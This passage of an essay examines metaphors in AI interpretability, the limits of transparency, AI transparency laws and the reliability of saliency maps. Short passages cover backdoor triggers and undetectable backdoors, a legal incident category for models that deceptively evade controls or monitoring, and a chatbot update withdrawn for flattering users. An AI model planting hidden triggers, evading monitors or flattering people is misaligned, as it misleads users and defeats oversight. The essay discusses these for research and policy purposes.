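Some of the 0.22 may come from differences in the facts, though. A framing effect is supposed to be what remains when the facts are the same, but a story about campaign tactics contains different information from one about the candidates' policies.

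Several of the more detailed results are also reasons for caution. For science and education topics, the effect of metaphorical ideas was only 0.11, compared with 0.23 for other topics. The effect of both kinds of metaphor together was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter. That gap could be due to chance, or to journals being less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Metaphors also changed people's beliefs more than their attitudes, and Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Only ten experiments measured intentions, but choosing a research method is more like an intention than a belief.

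### Metaphors for AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They took published articles for general readers, some about language models and others about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, and edited them into two versions. One version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Each participant read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and afterwards, such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

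Each of 718 people read one of these versions. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that the wording has an effect and that it has none. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. The result was inconclusive for the other measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that question, but with so many comparisons one such result could easily be chance.

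Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a passage that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The second change is less certain, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after. The first change shows that a single session can shift people's opinions, so the lack of an effect from human-like wording probably isn't just due to the survey's inability to detect one. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style, but they leave open what years of exposure might do.

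This experiment used human-like words rather than words of sight, so it doesn't test whether talk of looking inside a model affects anyone. The phrase "the mechanisms behind them" is itself a spatial metaphor, because it places the explanation behind the thing it explains. Hou and colleagues were therefore partly comparing one metaphor with another, which supports the doubt about whether any description is neutral.

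Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own metaphors instead of supplying them. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked Americans what AI is like and collected 11,790 usable answers. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. The most common were tools and brains, with 10% each, followed by search engines with 9%. "Black box" isn't among the 20, so it may be less natural to the public than to researchers.

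The metaphors helped predict people's attitudes. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey accounted for 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. When Cheng and colleagues added the metaphors, along with scores for how warm, competent and human-like each one made AI sound, the figure rose to 21%. For willingness to use AI, it rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

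These figures don't show that metaphors cause attitudes. Someone who calls AI a thief because it copies other people's writing already has an objection to AI and is using the metaphor to state it.

### How researchers differ from these readers

Most participants in these experiments read for a few minutes, whereas an interpretability researcher knows the subject and may work on it for years. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter only when people need them to understand a topic, and that crime may be too familiar to need one. If they are right, a researcher who can define "circuit" without mentioning electronics should be hard to influence. Researchers also get feedback, because a tool that seemed promising may turn out to predict nothing, while the participants who recommended more police for Addison never found out whether it worked.

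But there are also reasons to expect a larger effect on researchers. They hear the same metaphors for years, often from the start of their training. The Northeastern course, for example, opens by asking how to "peer inside" a language model. If early metaphors affect how people interpret later information, as the 2011 experiments suggest, then the metaphors students hear in their first week may influence them more than any phrase in a finished paper. Researchers also have to choose between methods before anyone knows which will work, so they have less to guide them than someone with settled opinions about crime.

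Expertise can also make people slower to change their approach. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, describe the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire, in which the firefighters who died kept their equipment and tried the techniques they had learned. Their foreman survived by dropping his tools and lighting a second fire to clear a safe space. The firefighters' problem was their training, not a metaphor, but the case shows that experience doesn't always protect people from misunderstanding their situation.

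Anthis and colleagues did study professionals, conducting 57 interviews with people who work in AI in 2021 and 2023. They also analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They found that people disagreed, for example, about whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, and used such descriptions to cope with practical difficulties, such as explaining their work to their families. This is useful evidence that professionals think about AI in different ways. But only 16% of the participants were researchers, and Anthis and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's way of describing AI had changed a technical decision.

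### What would show that a metaphor steers research

One kind of evidence would be a method that researchers chose because of an image. To show this, a historian would need notes or proposals, written before the choice, in which the researchers draw the method from the image, and evidence that they could have used a different one. Schön's paintbrush developers meet part of this standard, since they compared the brush to a pump before running their new experiments. The name of a finished tool proves very little, since its inventors may have chosen the name after building it.

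A test that researchers didn't run because of an image would also count, but it's harder to find. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite a possible example from police work, described by the criminal justice scholar George Kelling. Police wanted to set traps for a serial rapist, so they withheld information that could have prevented some of his attacks on 11 girls over 15 months. Kelling blamed the police's view of themselves as hunters and wrote that the girls were victims "not only of a rapist, but of a metaphor".

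The metaphor may have influenced the police, but police forces also have ordinary reasons for keeping evidence secret. To attribute the secrecy to the metaphor, Kelling would need to show that similar forces with a different view of their job tended to warn the public.

In interpretability, the missing test might be whether the description of a feature predicts where it will be active in new text. Someone could collect papers that use the same tool on similar models and see whether researchers who write about "seeing" features run this test less often than those who write about "hypotheses". Even a clear difference would not establish that the wording caused it, because more careful researchers may both choose their words more carefully and test more carefully.

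Random assignment would remove that doubt. An experimenter could adapt the choice of topics in the Addison study by giving interpretability researchers the same account of a faulty model, the same imaginary budget and the same list of possible experiments. The list might include reading the activations, searching the training data and trying thousands of new inputs. The account would describe the model as a sealed box for half of the researchers, and as an animal with puzzling habits for the other half. If the first group chose the activations more often, the image would have caused the difference. The experiment would not need a neutral version to show only that the two images have different effects.

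The difficulty is finding enough researchers to take part. If the image had as large an effect as it did on the choice of topics in 2011, about 100 researchers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were only as large as in the two-option experiment of 2015, each group would need about 660 for the same chance. A university could run a more realistic version by randomly assigning students to two sections of the same course. Both sections would use the same software and exercises, but the teachers would introduce the subject with different images. The experimenters would compare the projects that students chose at the end of term.

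### Tools, money and access as the rival explanation

Researchers' metaphors may not cause anything. Researchers may simply choose methods that suit their tools, funding and data, then describe their work in whatever words fit. Anthropic's researchers have Claude's activations, so they study them and talk about looking inside. An auditor who can only send questions to a model studies its answers and talks about testing. If so, both would do the same work without these metaphors.

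Examples from politics have the same problem. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that after Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, new policies required longer sentences and the rate of imprisonment in the United States more than quadrupled. But a politician who already wanted longer sentences had a good reason to call the policy a war, so the example doesn't show that the metaphor led to the policies.

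Management scholars call metaphors and other descriptions used this way "strategic frames". According to Anthis and colleagues, a company or an industry deliberately adopts such a frame to advance its interests. One of their examples is recycling, which people used to lump together with burning rubbish under the name "resource recovery". Supporters of recycling changed the phrase to "resource recovery and recycling", which made recycling's advantages easier to notice, and the industry grew rapidly. The supporters' interests came before the new phrase, but the phrase may still have helped. So even if researchers' metaphors do follow from money and access, they could still have effects of their own.

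Cheng and colleagues found that, over the months of their survey, people became less likely to compare AI to a computer and more likely to compare it to a teacher or a friend. In the same period, companies released several new chatbots and more people began to use them. The simplest explanation is that people's metaphors changed because the products did.

Separating the two explanations would require cases in which access changes but the metaphors don't, or the reverse. For example, when a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can study activations they couldn't obtain before. If people who had always talked about testing models began to analyse activations, and only later began to talk about looking inside, access would be the better explanation. If groups with the same models, software and funding chose different experiments depending on their image of the model, access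 alone couldn't explain the difference.

A metaphor could also affect research without changing how researchers think. Amodei's "MRI for AI", for example, was meant partly for governments. An official who decides what to fund may know little about neural networks, and so resembles the readers of the Addison report more than a researcher does. If the image of a scanner persuades the official to pay for tools that analyse activations, researchers will probably use them, whatever they think of the image.

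In that case, funding decisions would be the place to look for an effect. An experimenter could send reviewers the same proposal with different metaphors and compare the scores. Judging by the political experiments, the difference would be small and would matter mainly for proposals close to the cut-off.

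## The black box and the demand for transparency

People who call a neural network a black box are usually complaining that they can't see inside it, and they think somebody should open it. The scientists who made the term popular in the 1950s wanted instead to know how much anyone could learn about a box without opening it.

### A method for sealed boxes

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a book on control and feedback in machines and living things, traces the black box problem to electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with terminals for input and output, applies whatever voltages or shocks seem useful, and tries to deduce the contents from what comes out. The problem sometimes arose with real equipment. When a secret bomb-sight developed a fault, someone had to decide, without breaking its seal, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought that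 people do much the same every day, as when a child learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

The experimenter first decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to record, then keeps a timed log. In one of Ashby's examples, the box has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 it hums at 240 cycles per second. The experimenter flips a switch marked K and the note rises to 480, then accidentally presses a button marked "!" and the box gets 20 degrees hotter. With a long enough log, the experimenter can check whether the same state and the same input always lead to the same next state. If they don't, the experimenter can record more variables or settle for predicting averages. Ashby concludes that anything one can learn about a box from given inputs and outputs can be obtained by reworking this log.

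One limit of the log is that some states cannot be revisited, as when an enemy mine explodes during the investigation. This is less of a problem with a neural network, because an engineer can restart it from the same weights. A more serious limit is that many mechanisms can produce the same log. As Ashby puts it, "The behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely."

The staircase lamp shows why. The network described earlier computed its output as A − 2B. Here is another one:

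- C = max(0, input 1 − input 2)
- D = max(0, input 2 − input 1)
- output = C + D

C is above zero only when switch 1 alone is up, and D only when switch 2 alone is up. So, as before, the output is 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise. Someone who could only flip the switches and watch the lamp could not tell the two networks apart. But only the second network's hidden layer keeps the information about which switch is up.

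Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, doesn't regard this as a defect. Glanville traces the idea to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and holds that nobody can open the box. The observer invents a pattern that connects inputs to outputs and tests it for "viability, not truth". That test is good enough for someone who only wants to know when the lamp will be on.

### How boxes close and what people miss when they open them

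The sociologist Bruno Latour used the term "black box" for things that people have stopped examining. *Pandora's Hope* (1999), in a passage quoted on the web page *Black boxing*, defines blackboxing as the process by which success makes the work of scientists and engineers invisible. When a machine works reliably, people attend only to what goes in and what comes out. Latour's example is an overhead projector, which a lecturer hardly notices until it breaks down and repairers spread its parts across the table.

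Scientific facts can become black boxes too. Latour describes a biologist in 1985 who used a computer to compare stretches of DNA. The biologist was unsure about nearly everything in the project except the computer and the double helix. A team of engineers had worked day and night on that computer, and Watson and Crick had raced their rivals to find the structure of DNA. By 1985 both were settled, and other people could build on them without repeating the arguments.

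The tools of interpretability are black boxes in this sense, but a neural network isn't, since nobody ever had an explanation of it and then stopped thinking about it. A researcher who downloads a published sparse autoencoder and uses its list of features may never ask how many entries its makers chose or which text they trained it on, and has less reason to ask if the tool works well.

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described the opposite movement. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), he thought scientific theories start as black boxes, become grey boxes when people can make out some structure, and end as glass boxes. Latour and Hanson could both be right, because a theory can become clearer to specialists while everyone else learns to rely on it without examining it.

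In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner questioned what sociologists found when they studied how engineers, firms and customers had shaped particular inventions. He complained that they explained where a technology came from but said little about how it later affected people's lives. In his view, they also focused on groups that had influenced the design, so they overlooked people who never had a say, and they avoided judging whether the result was good.

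The same complaint would apply to a complete diagram of a network that sorts job applications. The diagram might show that the network gives a lot of weight to gaps in employment, but not what happened to the applicants who had taken time off to care for a parent, or whether employers should use such a network at all.

### Reading every number in an open model

Mattioli and colleagues explain that in machine learning, the opposite of a black box is a transparent model, which people can understand directly. They contrast today's models with MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on drugs for infections. MYCIN applied explicit rules, so doctors could request the reasoning behind its advice.

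The term "black box" suggests that only a casing keeps people from explaining a neural network. Open-weight models provide a simple test of whether concealment is the obstacle, because their developers publish the weights for anyone with enough storage to download. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Someone who read one every second without sleeping would need nearly 13,000 years to finish, and still would not understand the model.

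A program can process the numbers much faster, but somebody still has to tell it what to calculate. Ashby's example is a pendulum, which has no casing. An experimenter releases it at 30 degrees and finds it at 10 degrees a quarter of a second later, then at −24. The experimenter therefore expects 10 degrees to lead to −24, but when released from 10 degrees, the pendulum moves only to 3. The angle was visible throughout, but the experimenter also needed the pendulum's speed, because a pendulum swinging through 10 degrees behaves differently from one that starts there at rest.

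A pendulum also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity and a surface film of moisture. Ashby therefore says that nobody studies all the facts about an object, and that much research consists of finding the right variables. In the original lamp network, A − 2B was one such variable.

The computer scientist Robin Hill rejects the term "black box". In *Bigger than a Blackbox*, Hill calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box" and says that we know exactly how it works. In Hill's view, it seems mysterious only because people try to match its parts to their own concepts, such as a dog's wet nose, and there is no reason a network should use them. People once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, for example, but nobody would expect to find those four in a network's weights.

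Hill is right that the arithmetic is open to inspection, but goes too far in calling the search for meaningful features misguided. Anthropic's experiment with Texas and California showed that some familiar concepts match something in a network, and researchers have to find out which ones by experiment.

In defense of the assumption, an explanation can reasonably be called "hidden" in plain numbers, as a message is hidden in a code. But "hidden" then means little more than "not yet found", and it no longer follows that publishing the numbers will help much.

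### Three causes of opacity

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the customer had failed an automated credit check. The firm that ran the check treated its method as a trade secret. The case, which eventually reached the European Union's highest court, helps distinguish the causes of opacity that people group under the phrase "black box".

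Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, which was the customer's immediate problem. The second is lack of expertise. If the firm had handed over a formula full of coefficients, a statistician could have read it, but the customer probably couldn't. The third is the system's complexity. If the firm had used a large neural network, its own engineers might not have known why this customer failed.

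| Cause | Who can't explain the decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People outside the company | Disclosure, or access for auditors who agree to keep the secrets |
| Lack of expertise | People without technical training | Teaching, plain explanations, or experts who act on their behalf |
| Complexity | Everyone, including the company's engineers | Research, more testing, or a simpler system |

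A remedy for one cause of opacity can be useless against another. Forcing a company to publish its model's weights ends the secrecy, but customers still can't read them. Teaching people statistics won't help them understand a network that statisticians don't understand. Even the best interpretability research can't help someone whose bank won't disclose which model it uses.

The causes also affect one another. Secrecy slows research into complexity, because outside scientists can't study activations they can't obtain. A company can also use complexity as an excuse. It may be true that nobody knows why the model behaves as it does, but the company still knows which data it used, which tests it skipped and which complaints it received.

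### Ananny and Crawford on seeing and knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) is the best-known critique of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. It describes the reasoning behind calls to open the box, in which observation leads to insight, insight to knowledge, and knowledge to the power to govern. It then sets out ten ways this reasoning can fail. The paper covers algorithmic systems in general, but most of the ten apply to neural networks, some even more strongly now than in 2018.

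In "Seeing without Knowing", Ananny and Crawford argue that transparency can favour seeing over understanding. They draw on research in education, where children learn about complex systems by building and changing them. The designers of some construction kits, for example, hid certain processes so that children could experiment with others. If the same holds for AI research, researchers can expect to learn more from ablation and steering than from looking at lists of features.

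Transparency has technical limits too. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas. Ananny and Crawford point out that the engineers had total access to the system but couldn't say precisely where in it the problem arose. The incident is good evidence that concealment is not the main obstacle.

Time also limits transparency. A company that published its code, training data and test results would describe its system only at one moment, and companies keep changing their systems. Some information also disappears as soon as a program has used it. Ananny and Crawford cite the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos's example of a program that infers something equivalent to a person's race, keeps it briefly in memory and discards it, so that a freedom-of-information request couldn't obtain it. Activations can be lost in the same way, since an ordinary chat service has no need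 to keep them all. An investigator who wants them must have them saved or rerun the same model on exactly the same input.

Disclosure can even make things harder to find. An organisation can hide a document by delivering it among hundreds of reams of other records. The same thing can happen without bad intentions. If Anthropic gave a regulator its full list of features for one Claude model, the regulator would have a great deal of information and little idea where to start.

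Disclosure can also do harm. Leonardo da Vinci withheld the details of a submarine design because he feared people would use it to commit murder at sea. A developer today might worry that publishing a method for detecting deception would help someone train a model to evade detection. But Ananny and Crawford warn against treating secrecy and total openness as the only choices. Edward Snowden, for example, gave documents to selected journalists, who decided what the public needed to know. AI companies can similarly give auditors different levels of access, as in the grey-box and white-box schemes.

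Two of Ananny and Crawford's other points are about what people do with information. Transparency often leaves individuals to find the facts, interpret them and act on them, but few people will compare companies' technical reports before using a chatbot. Publicity also only works on organisations that can be embarrassed or punished. They give the example of data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information and have carried on despite years of calls for openness. Their remaining two points, that transparency doesn't reliably build trust and that professionals use it to protect their own standing, apply to hospitals about as much as to AI companies.

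"Seeing without Knowing" (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency and concludes that people should look *across* a system, at the relations between its programs, users and institutions, instead of inside it. The limits don't fully support this conclusion. They show that seeing inside a system isn't enough to hold anyone accountable, but not that the inside is irrelevant. The technical limit has also weakened since 2018, because researchers can now trace some of a model's computations. Better tools won't remove the limits that concern power and the burden on individuals, because those don't depend on the technology.

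### What lies outside the box

People who want to open a black box have already decided where its boundary is. The AI researcher Maya Indira Ganesh, whom HOLO quotes, argues that the metaphor leads people to demand explanations of algorithms "rather than of the institutions that create and maintain them". Ashby would have said that a system is a list of variables that the investigator chooses. If the list contains only weights and activations, it leaves out at least four things that affect what a model does.

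Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes a question about how the developer acquires its training data. Anthropic's answer lists public web pages, material from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and text that the company generated itself. Nobody could reliably reconstruct that list from the model's weights. The answer is quite general, since it names kinds of data and not particular websites or contracts, but it earned the point available.

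The cause of a chatbot's behaviour can also lie in the software around the model. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, the standing instructions that the company's software gives the model. Examining the model's weights would not have revealed this change.

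Users and the company matter as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people too much. OpenAI reported that it had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. It also reported that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because other tests looked good. Researchers who examined such a model might well find a pattern of activations for flattery, but they would not find the company's decision to launch it.

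### What internal access adds

Internal access can still be useful. The two lamp networks give the same outputs for every position of the switches, so flipping switches cannot distinguish them. Suppose an electrician replaces the switches with dimmers, which can stop halfway. With both dimmers at one half, the first network has A = 1 and B = 0, so its output is 1 and the lamp is fully lit. In the second network, C and D are both 0 and the lamp is off. Anyone with the formulas could have predicted this difference before the dimmers were installed.

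An outsider could also have found the difference, but only by thinking to try dimmers. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, and someone has trained it to misbehave only after one particular sequence of five. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of that length, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

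An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to the input would push the model towards the bad behaviour, and so search much more efficiently for inputs that cause it. Casper and colleagues gave this as one reason for giving auditors access to more than outputs.

Internal access doesn't guarantee that a hidden trigger of this kind can be found, though. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists, examines a type of model much simpler than a language model. It proves that whoever trains such a model can plant a trigger that no practical method will detect, even with access to the complete network and its training data. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The result doesn't show that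 anyone could do the same to a large language model.

### What transparency means in law

When legislators ask for transparency, they mostly aren't asking for a mechanism that people can understand. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the word for several different duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to companies that develop the most powerful models, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

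| Law | Who has to inform whom | What they have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Makers of high-risk systems inform the organisations that use them | Instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Makers and users of some systems inform the public | Notice that people are dealing with AI, or that AI produced an image or recording |
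| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models inform regulators, other developers and the public | Technical documents and a public summary of the training data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations inform people affected by certain high-risk decisions | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| SB 53 | Large developers inform the public and the state | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days |
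| RAISE Act | Large developers inform the public and the state | A safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 13 comes closest to what researchers mean by transparency, because it requires that users be able to interpret a system's output. But a good manual could meet much of that requirement. None of these provisions requires anything like the "MRI for AI" that Amodei wants. A company could comply fully with SB 53 even if none of its staff knew how the model produced any of its answers.

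One kind of incident under SB 53 is close to the concerns of interpretability researchers. A developer must report a model that deceptively gets around the company's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tools that analyse activations might help a company notice such behaviour, but the law requires the report and leaves it to the company to find the behaviour.

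Article 86 promises an explanation of a decision, and a decision usually involves people and procedures as well as a model. The Austrian customer's case, which the court decided in February 2025 under the EU's older data protection law, shows what such an explanation might look like. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied. They added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The firm might instead tell the customer how different personal details would have changed the result.

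Ashby's experimenter could produce that last kind of explanation by changing one input at a time and watching the output. In this case, the judges demanded an explanation, rejected full disclosure of the mechanism as a way of giving one, and suggested a kind that doesn't require opening the box.

AI companies also use "transparency" in the legal sense. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish their safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and test results) to give "public visibility into safety practices". When a working group set up by California's governor published a draft report, Anthropic called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base" and said it could increase consumers' trust. Ananny and Crawford had found little research to support the claim about trust. Anthropic's *Policy on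 the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but argues that AI is now advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and governments need to play a larger part.

These proposals are sensible, and carrying them out is much easier than explaining a neural network. But calling both "transparency" causes trouble when people treat progress on one as progress on the other. A voter who hears that a state has passed an AI transparency law could easily think someone can now see how the models work.

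### Looking inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the language of looking inside to AI companies themselves. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts with the complaint that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It proposes that companies publish three measurements: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses.

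Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company detailed these metrics because it is concerned that AI may go from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of the research. Anthropic included computing power among them partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other things that go into AI research.

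The assumption that concealment is the obstacle fits a company much better than a neural network. Anthropic's managers can find out how much computing power each team uses, and the public can't, so publishing the figure solves most of the problem.

But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and here the companies did. In December 2026 Anthropic also published a record of its models' pretraining loss, after OpenAI had done the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the exchange and says that companies rarely share such data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Two models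 could therefore have the same loss and very different abilities.

Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. An assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn this way. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The article adds that until then, most of what the public knew about AI and its risks had come from AI companies.

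The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than they would learn from an ordinary company report, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

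METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that even the researchers who had seen it, on both sides, were very uncertain how to interpret it. If Anthropic had published everything, more people could have joined the argument, but they would probably have disagreed too.

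## Images, microscopes and brain scans

An image classifier is a network that takes in a photograph and scores possible labels for it, such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers have two standard ways to make pictures from one. A saliency map marks the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a score. Feature visualisation produces a new image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. People can take in both kinds of picture at a glance, so the pictures are a good way to test the assumption that seeing something is enough to recognise it.

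### How a network's numbers become a picture

A classifier small enough to compute by hand could take a strip of four pixels as input, with 0 for black and 1 for white. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get its score. In an example image, the two middle pixels form a white bar.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
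| Trained weights × image | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Random weights | 1 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Random weights × image | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

With the trained weights, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. This classifier's gradient is the row of trained weights, so the map gives pixel 1 the highest value even though that pixel is black. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that the gradient of such a classifier is the same for every image, so it can't show what mattered in a particular image. In a larger network the gradient does vary between images, but the map is often diffuse, with strong responses in places that seem unrelated to the object.

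Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the map takes on the shape of the bar. Integrated gradients, a popular method, does much the same with the average gradient across fainter and stronger versions of the image. Guided backpropagation instead changes how the gradient is calculated. It works backwards from the score through the layers and replaces negative values with zero at each neuron, which gives much crisper pictures.

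Feature visualisation uses gradients to change the image. The software starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the chosen neuron's activation, slightly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats this hundreds of times. With the trained weights above, it would brighten pixels 1 and 2 and darken the others. From the result, (1, 1, 0, 0), a viewer could see that the classifier responds to brightness on the left, which they would be unlikely to guess from a map of the bar.

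In a large network, this procedure on its own mostly produces speckled noise that activates the neuron strongly but contains nothing a viewer can recognise. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that tolerate small shifts survive. These constraints make the picture recognisable, so part of what a viewer recognises comes from them rather than from the network.

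### Why a recognisable picture passes for an explanation

Sankaran (2022) writes in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that a good data visualisation turns a taxing mental task into a perceptual one. Viewers who could never read a million gradients can see that a bright patch covers a dog's face. Sankaran adds that an explanation must also be faithful to the model, and the viewer can't tell from the picture whether it is.

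People also describe saliency maps as showing where a network "looks". When a person glances at a dog's face and says "dog", the glance is some evidence of how they knew. A classifier takes in every pixel at once, so the comparison makes a map that highlights the dog's face seem more informative than it is.

Some maps have exposed faults in classifiers. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed some of its answers to 27 students, 10 of whom said they would trust it. After the students saw maps that marked the snow, only 3 said so. A map that marked the wolf would have been much weaker evidence of a sound classifier than the snow maps were of a faulty one, because a method that outlined the main object in any photograph would produce the same map.

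Researchers can check a saliency map by changing the photograph. Fong and Vedaldi tested one that marked the back bumper of a truck. When they hid the bumper, the network's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper had not been raising the score. Their own method searches for the smallest region that makes the score collapse when blurred. Simpler versions of the method also had faults, such as one that lowered the score by adding swirls to the rim of a cup without removing the cup. Fong and Vedaldi then required masks to be smooth and to still work when shifted slightly.

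Researchers have run similar tests on feature visualisation. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two photographs would activate a given part of a network more. People who had studied feature visualisations chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the pictures do carry information. But people who had studied ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same part were right 92% of the time. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later altered networks so that their feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns, while the networks handled normal photographs as before.

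AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem with text. Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. When they searched a different collection of sentences, the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence.

### What the microscope lends to interpretability

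Olah and colleagues based their case for studying single neurons on the history of the microscope. In their account, microscopes had little scientific use for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665 with the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells relied on description, without statistics, and still changed biology. They offer this as reassurance to researchers who worry that pictures of neurons aren't scientific enough. The analogy also implies that researchers will find a new kind of object to study, as biologists did with cells, rather than just describe familiar ones in more detail.

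Hooke's drawing shows "little boxes in a slice of cork", in the words of Science News' *Microscopes have come a long way since 1665*. The boxes were the walls of dead cells. Hooke could not tell from them that all living things are made of cells. Theodor Schwann proposed a general theory of that kind in 1839, 174 years after Hooke's drawing. Olah and colleagues, who chose this example, quote three of Schwann's claims and note that the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". They likewise offer their own claims about features as bold statements that may prove false.

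The choice of the microscope as an example also matters, because the microscope turned out to work. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Observers detected the rays by watching for a faint glow to brighten, and dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays. The observers went on reporting the same readings. N-rays did not exist, which nobody could have learned by watching the glow more carefully.

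The analogy also depends on different networks having similar parts. Olah and colleagues ask what biology would be like if every species had completely different components in its cells. Biologists would then have to start again with each species. In four well-known image networks, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

Their evidence that these neurons detect curves is much better because it goes well beyond pictures. They started with a feature visualisation, which alone would have given them only a picture of some curves. They then collected the photographs that activated each neuron, tested the neurons on artificial curves at different angles, and rotated images to see when one neuron stopped responding and the next one started. They also studied the weights leading into the neurons and how later layers used the neurons' outputs.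 Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

### What a brain scan can and can't show

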